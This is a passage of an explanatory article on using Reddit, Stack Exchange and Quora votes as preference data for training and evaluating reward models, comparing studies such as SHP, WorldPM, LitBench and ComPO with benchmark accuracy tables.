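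Stack Exchange has the timing problem too. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019) examined the short comments that users leave beneath answers on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site. Earlier comments tended to score higher on 78% of the 46,935 answers with at least five upvoted comments. Timing may affect answers differently, but being early probably gives them at least some advantage.

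### How well models predict the labels

The text of two comments carries a good deal of information about which one voters preferred, which suggests that scores aren't mostly luck. The Stanford researchers trained FLAN-T5-xl, an open language model from Google, on all of SHP. Using only the text, it picked the preferred comment in 72–73% of pairs from posts it had not seen in training. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits.

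These figures cover only pairs that fit into 512 tokens (word pieces), or somewhat under 400 words for the question and both comments together. Because training on longer inputs didn't work, the researchers shortened long questions and skipped any pair that was still too long. We therefore can't assume the same accuracy for the long, detailed answers that a legal or medical question may need.

DialogRPT reached 68.3% accuracy on Gao and colleagues' test pairs from 2013. A baseline using reply length scored only 53.1%, and one that averaged the typical success of each word scored 57.1%, so voters weren't just rewarding long comments or certain words. We can't use the gap between 68.3% and SHP's 72–73% to judge which dataset has better labels, since the subreddits, the rules for making pairs and the models all differ.

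Gao and colleagues also report their model's scores for five possible replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). An offer of a free textbook gets the highest predicted score for upvotes, 0.61, and "Me too!" gets the lowest, 0.17. Removing the marker for the textbook's link lowers the offer's score only slightly. This is encouraging, because the offer is the most useful of the five replies. But when they trained models on the number of direct replies instead, the offer scored lower than "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" The rank correlation between upvotes and direct replies on Reddit was only 0.35.

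Nobody knows how accurate a reward model could get on either dataset, because some labels depend on who happened to read the thread. SHP's 385,000 pairs also contain far fewer than 385,000 independent judgments. If the last of 50 comments has the highest score, it can be the preferred reply in 49 pairs, all of which depend on that comment's votes. A model can memorise such a comment instead of learning why people liked it, so the Stanford researchers advise making only a few training passes over the data.

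A model can predict votes well without being a good judge of helpfulness, particularly where people vote for other reasons. Researchers still use Reddit pairs to test how well models judge creative writing. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests reward models on 2,480 comparisons of Reddit stories from the LitBench benchmark. A high score suggests that a model has good literary judgement, or at least judgement similar to the readers'.

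### Do larger vote margins give better labels?

A comment with a score of 200 beats a comment with a score of 20 more clearly than it beats one with 190. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to train only on pairs with a large score gap, though doing so seems sensible.

The Stanford researchers trained one FLAN-T5-xl model on all the askculinary pairs, and another only on pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score, with no more than five pairs per post. The second model had less data but was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and the researchers saw no real downside on the rest. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the ratio and how much from the five-pair limit, which also keeps a few busy threads from dominating the training data.

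*GuessTheKarma* (2018) compared the Reddit scores of pairs of images with the preferences of people who saw them in an online game. The scores predicted these preferences rather poorly unless the difference in scores was huge, though they did better for images from smaller subreddits. The study tested images rather than written answers, but the players' choices are a useful check on the votes because they come from outside Reddit.

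Wang and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the size of the vote margin hardly matters. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes (1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more), trained a model on each group and tested it on outside benchmarks. On PPE-Human, which is built from Chatbot Arena votes, the model trained on the smallest margins scored 63.1% and the one trained on the largest scored 62.5%. The smallest-margin model scored lower on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but higher on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%), which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors. Wang and colleagues see no significant variation in these results. The differences on the last two benchmarks aren't tiny, but they go in opposite directions.

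These results may be compatible. Stanford used the ratio of the scores, while Wang and colleagues used the difference, and these measures can rank the same pairs very differently. Scores of 4 and 2 meet Stanford's condition although they differ by only two votes. Scores of 200 and 180 fail it, but would fall into Wang and colleagues' group with the largest margins.

Neither measure captures how much evidence there is. Suppose two comments are equally good and each upvote goes to one of them at random. Comments start with a score of 1, so scores of 4 and 2 mean that four upvotes split three to one. A split at least that uneven happens 63% of the time. Scores of 40 and 20 have the same ratio, but a split at least that uneven happens only about 1% of the time. A developer who wants reliable labels should therefore consider the total number of votes as well as the ratio.

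The tests also differed. Stanford measured how well a model predicts more votes from the same subreddit, where cleaner labels should help directly. Wang and colleagues measured how well it predicts other people's judgements of assistant replies. If those people want different things from the voters, cleaning up the votes won't remove that difference. The amount of data may also matter, because random label errors tend to cancel out over a very large number of pairs, and askculinary has only about 46,000 for training.

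Errors from exposure consistently favour early comments, so they don't cancel out like this. A minimum ratio doesn't remove them. In the simulation with two equally good comments, the earlier one got three times the upvotes, and in the thread that became popular late, the wrong comment won by a ratio of about 2.5. Both pairs would pass a minimum ratio of 2.

### Accuracy and visible scores

The Stanford researchers warn that choosing pairs carefully doesn't fix every problem. Most comments in SHP cite no sources for their claims, and voters may not check them. The exception is askhistorians, where strict moderators expect citations, but it supplies fewer than 1% of the pairs. The researchers also removed the addresses behind hyperlinks and kept only the linked words, so the text given to a reward model often doesn't show whether "this study" linked to an actual study.

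The researchers add that the labels might have been different if people had voted without seeing the scores. Their rule about time addresses the head start of early comments, but not herding. A late comment that gets a few lucky upvotes can attract more because of them, and then enter SHP as the preferred reply. The researchers don't know whether a visible score changes what readers think of a comment or only how they vote. They caution that a model trained on SHP may not generalise to people who judge independently, as annotators and Chatbot Arena visitors do.

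## Reddit-trained reward models tested on judgements of assistant replies

Reward models trained on Reddit votes do only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two good assistant replies people prefer. They do much better when one reply has a clear fault. The most direct evidence comes from WorldPM, a project by Alibaba's Qwen team. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange data, using 800,000 preference pairs from each site, and gave the resulting reward models the same tests.

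### Three forums, one language model

Two of the tests, PPE-Human and RMB, record preferences. PPE-Human uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and RMB uses pairs labelled mainly by GPT-4, with some checking by people. In the other three tests, many pairs contain a reply with a definite error. PPE-Objective, for example, is an average over five sets of questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. ArmoRM, an open reward model, is included for comparison. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

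| Training data | PPE-Human | RMB | PPE-Objective | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 89.8 |

The Reddit-trained model's 55.1% on PPE-Human is above chance, and the size of the test set makes a fluke unlikely. Even if a third of the 16,038 votes were ties, which don't count towards accuracy, the standard error would be only about half a percentage point. But the model predicted visitors' choices less accurately than always picking the longer reply, which reached 59.8%. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested reached 66.6%.

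PPE-Human is also a hard test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took the replies from 20 popular, strong models, most of them already trained on human feedback, because they expected such replies to be harder to tell apart. On RewardBench, where the faults are often plainer, the Reddit-trained model scores 77.0%, eight points more than the Quora-trained one. If the home baker asks about her dense bread, the Reddit-trained model can probably recognise a reply that ignores the question, but it would be much less reliable at choosing between two sound explanations of rising times.

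The PPE-Human result probably matters more to a developer who wants to improve an assistant that is already good. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, Frick and colleagues retrained one copy of a language model with each of nine reward models. Accuracy on PPE-Human was the best predictor of how well the copies did, while scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with their performance. The copy trained with the least accurate reward model on PPE-Human (56.6%) had an Arena rating of 1173, about the same as the unaltered model's 1178. But the copy trained with another reward model, which had an accuracy of only 59.1%, was rated 1200, so a reward model with modest accuracy can still be useful.

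In their comparison of forums, Wang and colleagues don't name the subreddits they used or describe any rule about when comments were posted, so their Reddit pairs may include many jokes and many comments that scored higher because they were posted earlier. A reward model trained on Reddit data might well do better with SHP's stricter selection. They also report only one result per forum, and a second training run could give a somewhat different result.

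### Fewer pairs from annotators do better

Wang and colleagues also trained a 7B reward model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, using the annotators' helpfulness ratings as labels. It scored 62.05% on PPE-Human, seven points higher than the Reddit-trained model, which had trained on more than a hundred times as many pairs. A model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs scored only slightly higher, at 62.8%.

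Wang and colleagues correct some of their results for length and formatting, so these scores are comparable only if they were all computed in the same way. The 62.05% is uncorrected (the corrected figure is 63.32%). The forum results aren't labelled either way, but they seem to be uncorrected too, because Wang and colleagues' scores for two well-known reward models nearly match the uncorrected scores from Frick and colleagues. ArmoRM gets 60.2% from Wang and 60.6% from Frick, and Athene-RM-70B gets 66.4% and 66.6%. The training recipes also differ in details such as batch size, but that seems unlikely to account for seven points.

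The 7B model reached 65.5% when trained on RLHFlow, a public collection of preference data with about 800,000 pairs, so a dataset of that size is not too large to learn from. The source of the pairs matters far more than their number for predicting Chatbot Arena votes, at least at this scale.

### More votes help with errors but not with taste

Because Stack Exchange did best, Wang and colleagues used it alone for their main experiment. They collected about 15 million pairs and used them to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Throughout training, they measured the loss (lower is better) on 12 outside test sets.

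On tests with replies that look good but are off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong, the loss followed a power law for all three model sizes, falling by roughly the same proportion with each doubling of the data. On questions with checkable answers, only the 72B model kept improving on every test set. The 7B model improved slightly on some programming and instruction-following questions but got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these test sets.

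More training data didn't help much with subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues tested these with three sets of judgements: the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE-Human, the annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's verdicts on helpfulness in RMB. As the training data grew, the losses soon levelled off, and some rose. In separate runs with the 7B model, going from 800,000 to 2 million Stack Exchange pairs raised accuracy on PPE-Human only from 62.8% to 63.1%, while accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 72.5% to 74.0%.

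Part of the reason may be that voters and test-makers agree about errors. A Stack Exchange reader who sees that a program crashes has a reason to vote it down, and a reward model that makes the same judgement scores better on a test with a correct answer. More votes give the model more examples of errors. But if voters like terse solutions and Chatbot Arena visitors like detailed ones, more votes only train the model to match the voters' taste more closely.

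### How much is length and formatting?

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by separating style from the rest of the reward model's judgement. They measured four features of each reply: its length in tokens, and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, they compared the two replies as follows:

style difference = (amount in y₀ − amount in y₁) / (amount in y₀ + amount in y₁)

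A reply of 300 tokens beside one of 100 tokens gives 200/400, or 0.5, before they rescale the values. They then combined the style differences with the difference in reward scores:

R = α × (difference in reward scores) + β₁ × (difference in length) + … + β₄ × (difference in bold passages)

They chose the weights so that sigmoid(R) predicted the judges' choices as well as possible. Each reward model therefore gets the style adjustment that helps it most, so the remaining differences between models should have more to do with content. Setting the β weights to zero removes the adjustment.

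The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators follow detailed guidelines, but a substantial one on the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's verdicts, where the difference grew with more training data and larger models. The 72B model had seemed no better than the 7B model at subjective judgements, but after the adjustment it did better, except on GPT-4's verdicts, where it still did slightly worse.

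The reward models seem to start by relying on length, which fits most pairs, and then gradually stop as they learn other ways to predict votes. Wang and colleagues split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won but only 57% of those where the shorter one won. The first figure then stayed roughly the same, while the second kept rising.

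A reward model's early reliance on length would help it on PPE-Human, where judging by length alone gives 59.8%. As the model relies less on length, it loses some of this advantage but improves in other ways, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. This would explain much of the flat trend on the Chatbot Arena votes, though Wang and colleagues didn't measure the effects separately.

They did find a similar pattern when they used the reward models to select replies. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 replies and the reward model picked one. Its picks got shorter on average as it trained on more votes. Two benchmarks used a language model to judge the picks, and the measured benefit of more votes depended partly on the judge's instructions. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, scores rose until about 10 million pairs.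 On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, the 72B model's picks scored highest after 600,000 pairs.

Style can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for it hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more votes still didn't lower the loss. Even with the adjustment, none of the subjective tests improved steadily with more data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that voters and judges also differ in ways the study didn't measure. They adjusted only for length and formatting, and mention emotional preferences and cultural tendencies as harder to capture.

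Some of the disagreements are also mistakes by the judges. In one pair from PPE-Human, a visitor asked for a proof or disproof of a claim about whole numbers: if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The visitor preferred a reply that claimed to prove it. The other reply correctly disproved it, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The vote-trained reward model scored the correct reply higher, which the test counts as an error. Wang and colleagues picked out such cases by hand, so we don't know how common they are.

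None of these findings come from Reddit data. Wang and colleagues didn't train on millions of Reddit pairs, compare model sizes on them or report a Reddit score adjusted for style. So we can't say whether the Reddit-trained model's 55.1% would rise with more votes, or whether a larger model would learn more from them. Their later finding that votes are a useful starting point for training on annotator comparisons also comes from Stack Exchange data.

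### SteamSHP on other people's comparisons

The older tests used SteamSHP-Large (780 million parameters) and SteamSHP-XL (3 billion), two reward models that Stanford released alongside SHP. Stanford trained both on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so their results don't isolate the effect of Reddit votes. The annotator comparisons in HH-RLHF should, if anything, have helped the models judge assistant replies.

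*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, compares SteamSHP-XL with several other judges, including the reward model from the open-source chatbot project Open Assistant and GPT-4, which the researchers asked to choose the better answer. The figures are again accuracies in percent, and dashes mark tests the paper doesn't report.

| Reward model or judge | Meta's helpfulness pairs | HH-RLHF helpfulness | HH-RLHF harmlessness | SHP |
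|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 |

Meta's helpfulness pairs are the fairest test of transfer here because SteamSHP-XL was not trained on any of them. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between replies from two variants of Meta's model. SteamSHP-XL predicted their choices barely better than chance, but many of the pairs were close. Even Meta's own helpfulness model was right only 54.7% of the time when annotators were unsure or thought the difference negligible, compared with 80.7% when they thought one reply significantly better. The length of the conversations may also have lowered SteamSHP-XL's accuracy. Meta's comparisons average nearly 800 tokens over several turns, while SHP's inputs are single-turn and limited to 512 tokens.

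SteamSHP-XL scored 66.8% on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, but this is weak evidence about votes because Stanford trained it on data from the same source. On the harmlessness pairs, it preferred the more harmful reply about two times in three, probably because it learned to reward attempts to answer the question. Both SHP commenters and helpful assistants try to do that, while the less harmful reply is often a refusal. Stanford warns that SHP isn't meant for reducing harm.

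Transfer was also poor in the other direction. Open Assistant's reward model matched SteamSHP-XL on both sets of helpfulness pairs but predicted only 55.0% of the Reddit voters' choices. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 80.0% of them, more than SteamSHP-XL did, and was also the most accurate on assistant replies. But Meta's pool of training data included 74,882 comparisons from SHP, so its model's results aren't evidence that annotators' preferences carry over to Reddit. They do suggest that one reward model can learn both sets of preferences if it trains on both.

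SteamSHP's accuracy was far higher on one group of five RewardBench subsets than the 52.8% on Meta's pairs. Lambert and colleagues report 85.8% for SteamSHP-Large and 85.5% for SteamSHP-XL, the same as for Llama-3-8B-Instruct used as a judge. Results on the individual subsets ranged from about 70% to 99%. WorldPM's results for Reddit showed a similar contrast, with high accuracy on RewardBench and low accuracy on close choices between capable models.

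In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), a model rewarded only for longer replies did better on Vicuna-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, than one trained with SteamSHP-XL. It also beat a model trained with Open Assistant's reward model, so the result is as much evidence that the benchmark favours longer replies as that Reddit votes make a poor training signal.

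Researchers still use SteamSHP as a judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SteamSHP-Large to evaluate its method on four subject areas from SHP. SteamSHP's scores are a reasonable way to estimate what voters in those subreddits would like, but given the results on Meta's pairs, they are much weaker evidence of which replies people would prefer from an assistant.

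In the DialogRPT study, Gao and colleagues used their models of Reddit feedback to rank machine-generated replies in a conversation, and human judges preferred the results. This is encouraging, but the ranking also used a separate model that scored how human-like a reply was. The improvement could have come from that model, from the votes or from both.

### Story votes and machine-written stories

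Votes are a more promising signal for fiction, because stories have no correct answer and people read them largely for enjoyment. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from WritingPrompts, a subreddit where users post stories in response to a prompt. They then tested whether one of the models predicted people's choices between stories written by language models.

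Fein and colleagues kept SHP's rule about time and also required both stories to have at least 10 upvotes and the winner to lead by a clear margin. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until wins were balanced between longer and shorter stories. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

A reward model built on an 8B Llama model correctly predicted the winning story in 78% of the test pairs. Fein and colleagues also used language models as judges without training them on votes, and the best of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted 73%. The researchers read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. Grammatical errors generally didn't distinguish losing stories from winning ones.

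In the test on machine-written text, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model ranked the stories, and 46 crowdworkers in the US and the UK compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked one. Ten to 13 people judged each pair. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41% of the time.

Fein and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit votes generalises to new machine-written stories. It does to some extent, but 57% is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, where any difference in quality should be easiest to see. The figure is also rather uncertain because the test used only 40 prompts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance here, although it had predicted 73% of the Reddit pairs. It had not been trained on these votes, so its drop suggests that the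 machine-written stories were harder to tell apart or that the crowdworkers often disagreed.

General-purpose judges now also train on these pairs. *EnGRICH* used LitBench as a test, but it also added examples from LitBench's training set to a wider training mixture and tested the resulting judge on writing from Chatbot Arena. Because the Reddit votes were only part of that mixture, a good result on Chatbot Arena wouldn't show that the votes transfer by themselves.

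### Noise, human writing or different preferences

Reddit votes might transfer poorly because the labels are noisy, because people rather than assistants wrote the training text, or because voters and assistant users want different things. Cleaner comparison pairs could address the first problem, adding some assistant replies to the training data could address the second, and using a different group of judges could address the third.

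Random noise alone is unlikely to be enough, since random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. As a rule of thumb, if a random share ε of the labels is wrong, N noisy pairs carry about as much information as N × (1 − 2ε)² clean ones. If 30% are wrong, Reddit's 800,000 pairs are equivalent to about 128,000 clean ones, about eighteen times as many as HelpSteer2 provided.

For the Reddit pairs to be worth only 7,000, random noise would have to flip about 45% of the labels. No model could then predict them with more than about 55% accuracy, yet DialogRPT reached 68% on Reddit pairs and Stanford's model 72–73%. Both projects used stricter rules for making pairs than Wang and colleagues describe, so their labels may be cleaner. But the labels in WorldPM would have to be much worse for random noise to explain the whole gap.

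Errors from exposure are more serious because they don't cancel out. Fein and colleagues tested how much they matter by training reward models built on a 1B Llama model. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule that the later story must win levelled off at 65% accuracy on their test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without the other filters, reached 70%, though it strongly favoured longer stories. The smaller, fully filtered training set did better than either. That set has an unfair advantage because the test pairs follow the same rules, and the second set's larger size may explain some of its gain over the first. Still, the results suggest that stricter rules would improve Reddit pairs like those in WorldPM.

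Wang and colleagues also tried to remove noise by scoring forum pairs with an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, and dropping those where it disagreed with the voters. For Quora, this raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 60.2% to 62.2% on PPE-Human. It made little difference for Stack Exchange, and they report no such test for Reddit.

Improvement after filtering doesn't show how useful Quora's original votes were, because filtering would also work on random labels. If a developer labelled pairs by coin toss and kept only those whose labels agreed with a good reward model, a new model trained on them would learn to copy that reward model.

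Wang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the pairs that the filter rejected, which they took to reflect genuine preferences rather than noise. Models trained on rejected Stack Exchange pairs scored about 38% on PPE-Human, well below chance, so they had learned a consistent preference in the wrong direction. But random labels would also produce this result if they were selected for disagreeing with a good reward model, because a model trained on them would learn the opposite of that model's judgements. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the rejected votes were genuine preferences or noise.

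Reddit's result can't be explained just by the fact that people wrote the training text either, because people also wrote the answers on Stack Exchange and Quora. Reward models trained on the same number of pairs from those sites scored 7.7 and 5.1 points higher on PPE-Human. Writing style may still matter. A Stack Exchange answer with an explanation, a list of steps and some code looks much more like an assistant's reply than a two-line Reddit comment does. Training on such comments gives a model few examples of comparisons between two long, polite and well-organised answers.

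Training on Reddit gave worse results than training on Quora on PPE-Human and RMB, which measure what judges like, but better results on RewardBench and slightly better ones on PPE-Objective. Noise doesn't explain this pattern well, because if Reddit's labels were just noisier, we'd expect Reddit to do worse on every test. A difference in preferences fits better. Reddit voters may agree with assistant users about which answers are wrong but disagree about which good answers are best. The results in *Llama 2* also fit this explanation, since Open Assistant's reward model was about as weak on Reddit voters' choices as SteamSHP-XL was on those of Meta's annotators. But each model was also judging an unfamiliar kind of text, so preferences may not be the only cause.

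To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the judges and the text one at a time. Readers of a baking subreddit could choose between two assistant replies about dense bread, without seeing any scores, while paid annotators made the same choice. If a Reddit-trained reward model predicted the readers' choices well but not the annotators', the main problem would be that the two groups have different preferences. If it predicted neither group's choices well, the annotators could then choose between pairs of Reddit comments. If the model predicted those choices well, that would suggest it had learned preferences the annotators share but couldn't apply them to an assistant's writing style.

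## Whether preferences carry over between subreddits and between forums

Two research groups seem to disagree about whether a reward model trained on one community's votes can predict another's, as it would if voters everywhere wanted much the same things from an answer. The Stanford group advises developers to use a model only on the kinds of subreddit it was trained on, because it will do poorly on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues trained models on different subjects within Stack Exchange, found little difference between them, and concluded that human preferences are "domain-agnostic".

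### Cooking, cars and mathematics

Stanford gives the example of a model trained on askculinary and tested on askcarguys, but doesn't report how much accuracy drops. Any measurement on askcarguys would also be imprecise, because it has only 117 test pairs, and an accuracy near 50% on so few pairs has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

A model trained on cooking votes might fail on cars because it lacks the knowledge of brakes needed to recognise a wrong diagnosis. It might also fail if car enthusiasts upvote blunt one-line answers while cooks upvote explanations. Only such a difference in taste would show that the two communities disagree about what makes an answer good, and the warning doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

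The same researchers trained one model on all 18 subreddits and got good accuracy on most of them, so the communities' preferences don't conflict too much for one model to learn. But the model's input includes the question, so it could learn one standard for posts about cooking and another for posts about car repair.

Wang and colleagues divided Stack Exchange into its programming site Stack Overflow, its mathematics site, and the remaining 170 or so sites. They trained a reward model on each part, starting from the same 7B language model, and evaluated each one on the five tests they had used to compare forums. The last row of the table gives the gap between Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange on the same tests. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

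| Training votes | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Math Stack Exchange | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Other Stack Exchange sites | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 |
| Gap between best and worst topic | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Gap between best and worst forum | 7.7 | 4.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 11.8 |

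A model trained only on votes for mathematics answers predicts Chatbot Arena visitors' choices about as well as one trained on votes from 170 other sites. The results also hardly changed when Wang and colleagues gave more weight to Stack Overflow's rarer topics. This suggests that the votes used to train a general assistant needn't cover every subject users will ask about.

Changing the forum made far more difference than changing the topic, more than ten times as much on PPE-Human. Stack Exchange sites share a format and fairly strict moderation, so switching topics between them leaves much of the community's culture unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to consistent preferences among "users within the same forum community", a narrower claim than "domain-agnostic" suggests.

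### Agreeing with outsiders and agreeing with each other

The two groups also tested their models on different things. Stanford's warning is about how well a model predicts another subreddit's votes. The comparison of Stack Exchange topics measures how well each model predicts outside judgements, mostly of assistant replies. Two models can do equally well on that test while making different predictions.

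Two reward models that each get 63% of PPE-Human right can still disagree often. If their errors are independent, they pick the same reply in only about 53% of pairs (0.63² + 0.37²), and if they never make the same error, they do so in just 26%. The Stack Exchange models surely agree more often than that, because they started from the same language model, but their scores don't show how often. Mathematicians and programmers could therefore have quite different tastes in answers and still match the tastes of Chatbot Arena's visitors about equally well.

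The language models differ too. Stanford used FLAN-T5-xl, with about 46,000 training pairs from askculinary. Qwen2.5-7B is newer and larger, and probably contained more knowledge of most subjects before any training on votes. If some of the drop between cooking and cars came from missing knowledge, the drop should be smaller with a current model.

The findings don't contradict each other, because the tests were different. Wang and colleagues changed the topic, kept the forum and tested on outsiders' judgements. In Stanford's example, both the topic and the community change, and the test uses the new community's votes. To tell how much of Stanford's drop comes from community taste, we would need evidence from communities that share a topic, or from models tested directly on other communities' votes.

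### From one forum's votes to another's

Wang and colleagues tested whether preferences carry over between datasets by training separate models on Stack Exchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, then having each predict the preferences in the other three. They conclude that the Stack Exchange model generalised best among the forum models and that Stack Exchange can represent the other sources.

The ranking supports the choice of Stack Exchange as training data. It is weaker evidence that voters on the forums agree, because a model trained on the best available substitute for Reddit votes may still predict those votes much less accurately than a model trained on Reddit. Some datasets are also harder to predict than others, so Wang and colleagues compare models on each test set separately. Low accuracy on Reddit votes could mean that Redditors have unusual tastes or that their votes are noisy.

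The filtering experiment described earlier seems to offer a way to tell these apart. Dropping the pairs whose labels conflicted with an existing reward model's scores improved the Quora-trained model on all five tests, including from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB and from 60.9% to 74.4% on RM-Bench. Before filtering, the Quora-trained model was more than ten points behind the Stack Exchange one on both tests. Afterwards it was level on RMB and slightly ahead on RM-Bench.

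The same reward model chose which pairs to keep on both sites, which made the two datasets more alike, so this doesn't show that Quora and Stack Exchange voters share the same preferences once Quora's noise is removed. The small effect on Stack Exchange is easier to interpret. Removing disputed votes there does little to improve agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors. In a further run with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, Wang and colleagues kept only those where two strong reward models both agreed with the voters, and PPE-Human rose only from 63.1% to 63.6%.

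### Subreddits with the same topic and different norms

Subreddits on the same subject can reward different things. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, including askscience and its parody, shittyaskscience, where people give joke answers to science questions.

To isolate the effect of tone, Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite each comment in five versions, for example from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping its content. Comparing the popular comments in two such subreddits wouldn't isolate it, because nearly everyone in the parody is sarcastic. They fine-tuned DialogRPT separately for each subreddit to predict votes, then measured how the predicted score changed with the tone. Given the comment, the post and the time, these models picked the higher-scoring of two real comments 73.9% of the time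 on average.

Askscience favoured supportive and serious comments, and rewarded support more strongly than the parody subreddit did. In the politics subreddits, formal and neutral comments had similar predicted votes, but very casual comments had fewer. All the subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, but the strength of that preference varied.

People also write differently in different subreddits. Park and colleagues compared users' comments in wallstreetbets, a subreddit known for crude jargon and risky trades, with the same users' comments in stocks. The users were more polite, more formal and less humorous in stocks. The study doesn't measure whether they also vote differently there, but if they do, a subreddit's preferences depend on local custom as well as on who its members are.

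Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so these results are reliable only if the vote predictors work well on artificial text. The predictors learned from ordinary comments, which must include few very toxic answers from askscience.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 45 subreddits in *PrefPalette*. They trained small models to measure 19 attributes of a comment, such as humour, empathy and verbosity, and another model to predict votes from the comment and those attributes. This second model learned how much weight to give each attribute in each context. Verbosity had the most influence in AskHistorians and the least in NoStupidQuestions. Sarcasm mattered most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about obeying foolish orders to the letter.

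These weights show how much the model uses an attribute but not whether voters like it. Li and colleagues checked this for verbosity and found that more verbose comments did slightly better in AskHistorians (a correlation of 0.12 with preference) and slightly worse in HighQualityGifs (−0.06). Verbosity explains very little of the voting in either subreddit. Using all 19 attributes raised average accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.9%.

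The gap between trained and untrained models looks much larger. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the votes without training it on them, and it was right 57.9% of the time on average. If 84.9% were the highest accuracy possible, a model that had learned only what people like in general would miss most of what can be predicted about a subreddit's votes.

But the trained models, which had learned from votes cast in 2022, did much worse on comments from January 2023. The best model's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3%, and a simpler reward model, trained on posts and comments without information about time, fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, which is below GPT-4o's average on the original test. Community norms are unlikely to change that much in a few weeks. The models had probably learned things that don't last, such as which news stories or running jokes were popular, and their training data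 may have included other comments from the original test threads. The gap on the original test therefore exaggerates how distinctive each community's lasting preferences are.

Li and colleagues list GPT-4o's results for seven subreddits. It did best on AskHistorians (66.8%), explainlikeimfive (62.4%) and NoStupidQuestions (61.3%), where people mostly want information. It did worst on AskOuija (53.4%), where users spell out joke answers one letter at a time, and ProgrammerHumor (55.6%). Seven subreddits are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit Stanford's decision to collect votes for SHP only where it expected members to value useful answers. SHP includes two of GPT-4o's three best subreddits.

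### Telling the model which community is asking

A reward model trained on many subreddits could apply the right standard in each if it were told which subreddit a question came from. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting the subreddit's name before the question. Its dataset, ComPRed, has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups. Like SHP, it includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher, but it also requires that score to be at least twice the other comment's.

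The subreddits in the science group differ mostly by topic, from dentistry to geology. Those in the politics group often discuss the same events from opposing positions. In the history group, AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while the history subreddit takes similar questions but doesn't require such answers.

Kumar and colleagues first trained reward models with and without the names. They then trained language models to write comments, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO gives each reply an implied score:

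implied score = β × log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the starting model)

It puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models, which makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply voters preferred. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. In ComPO, both probabilities also depend on the subreddit's name.

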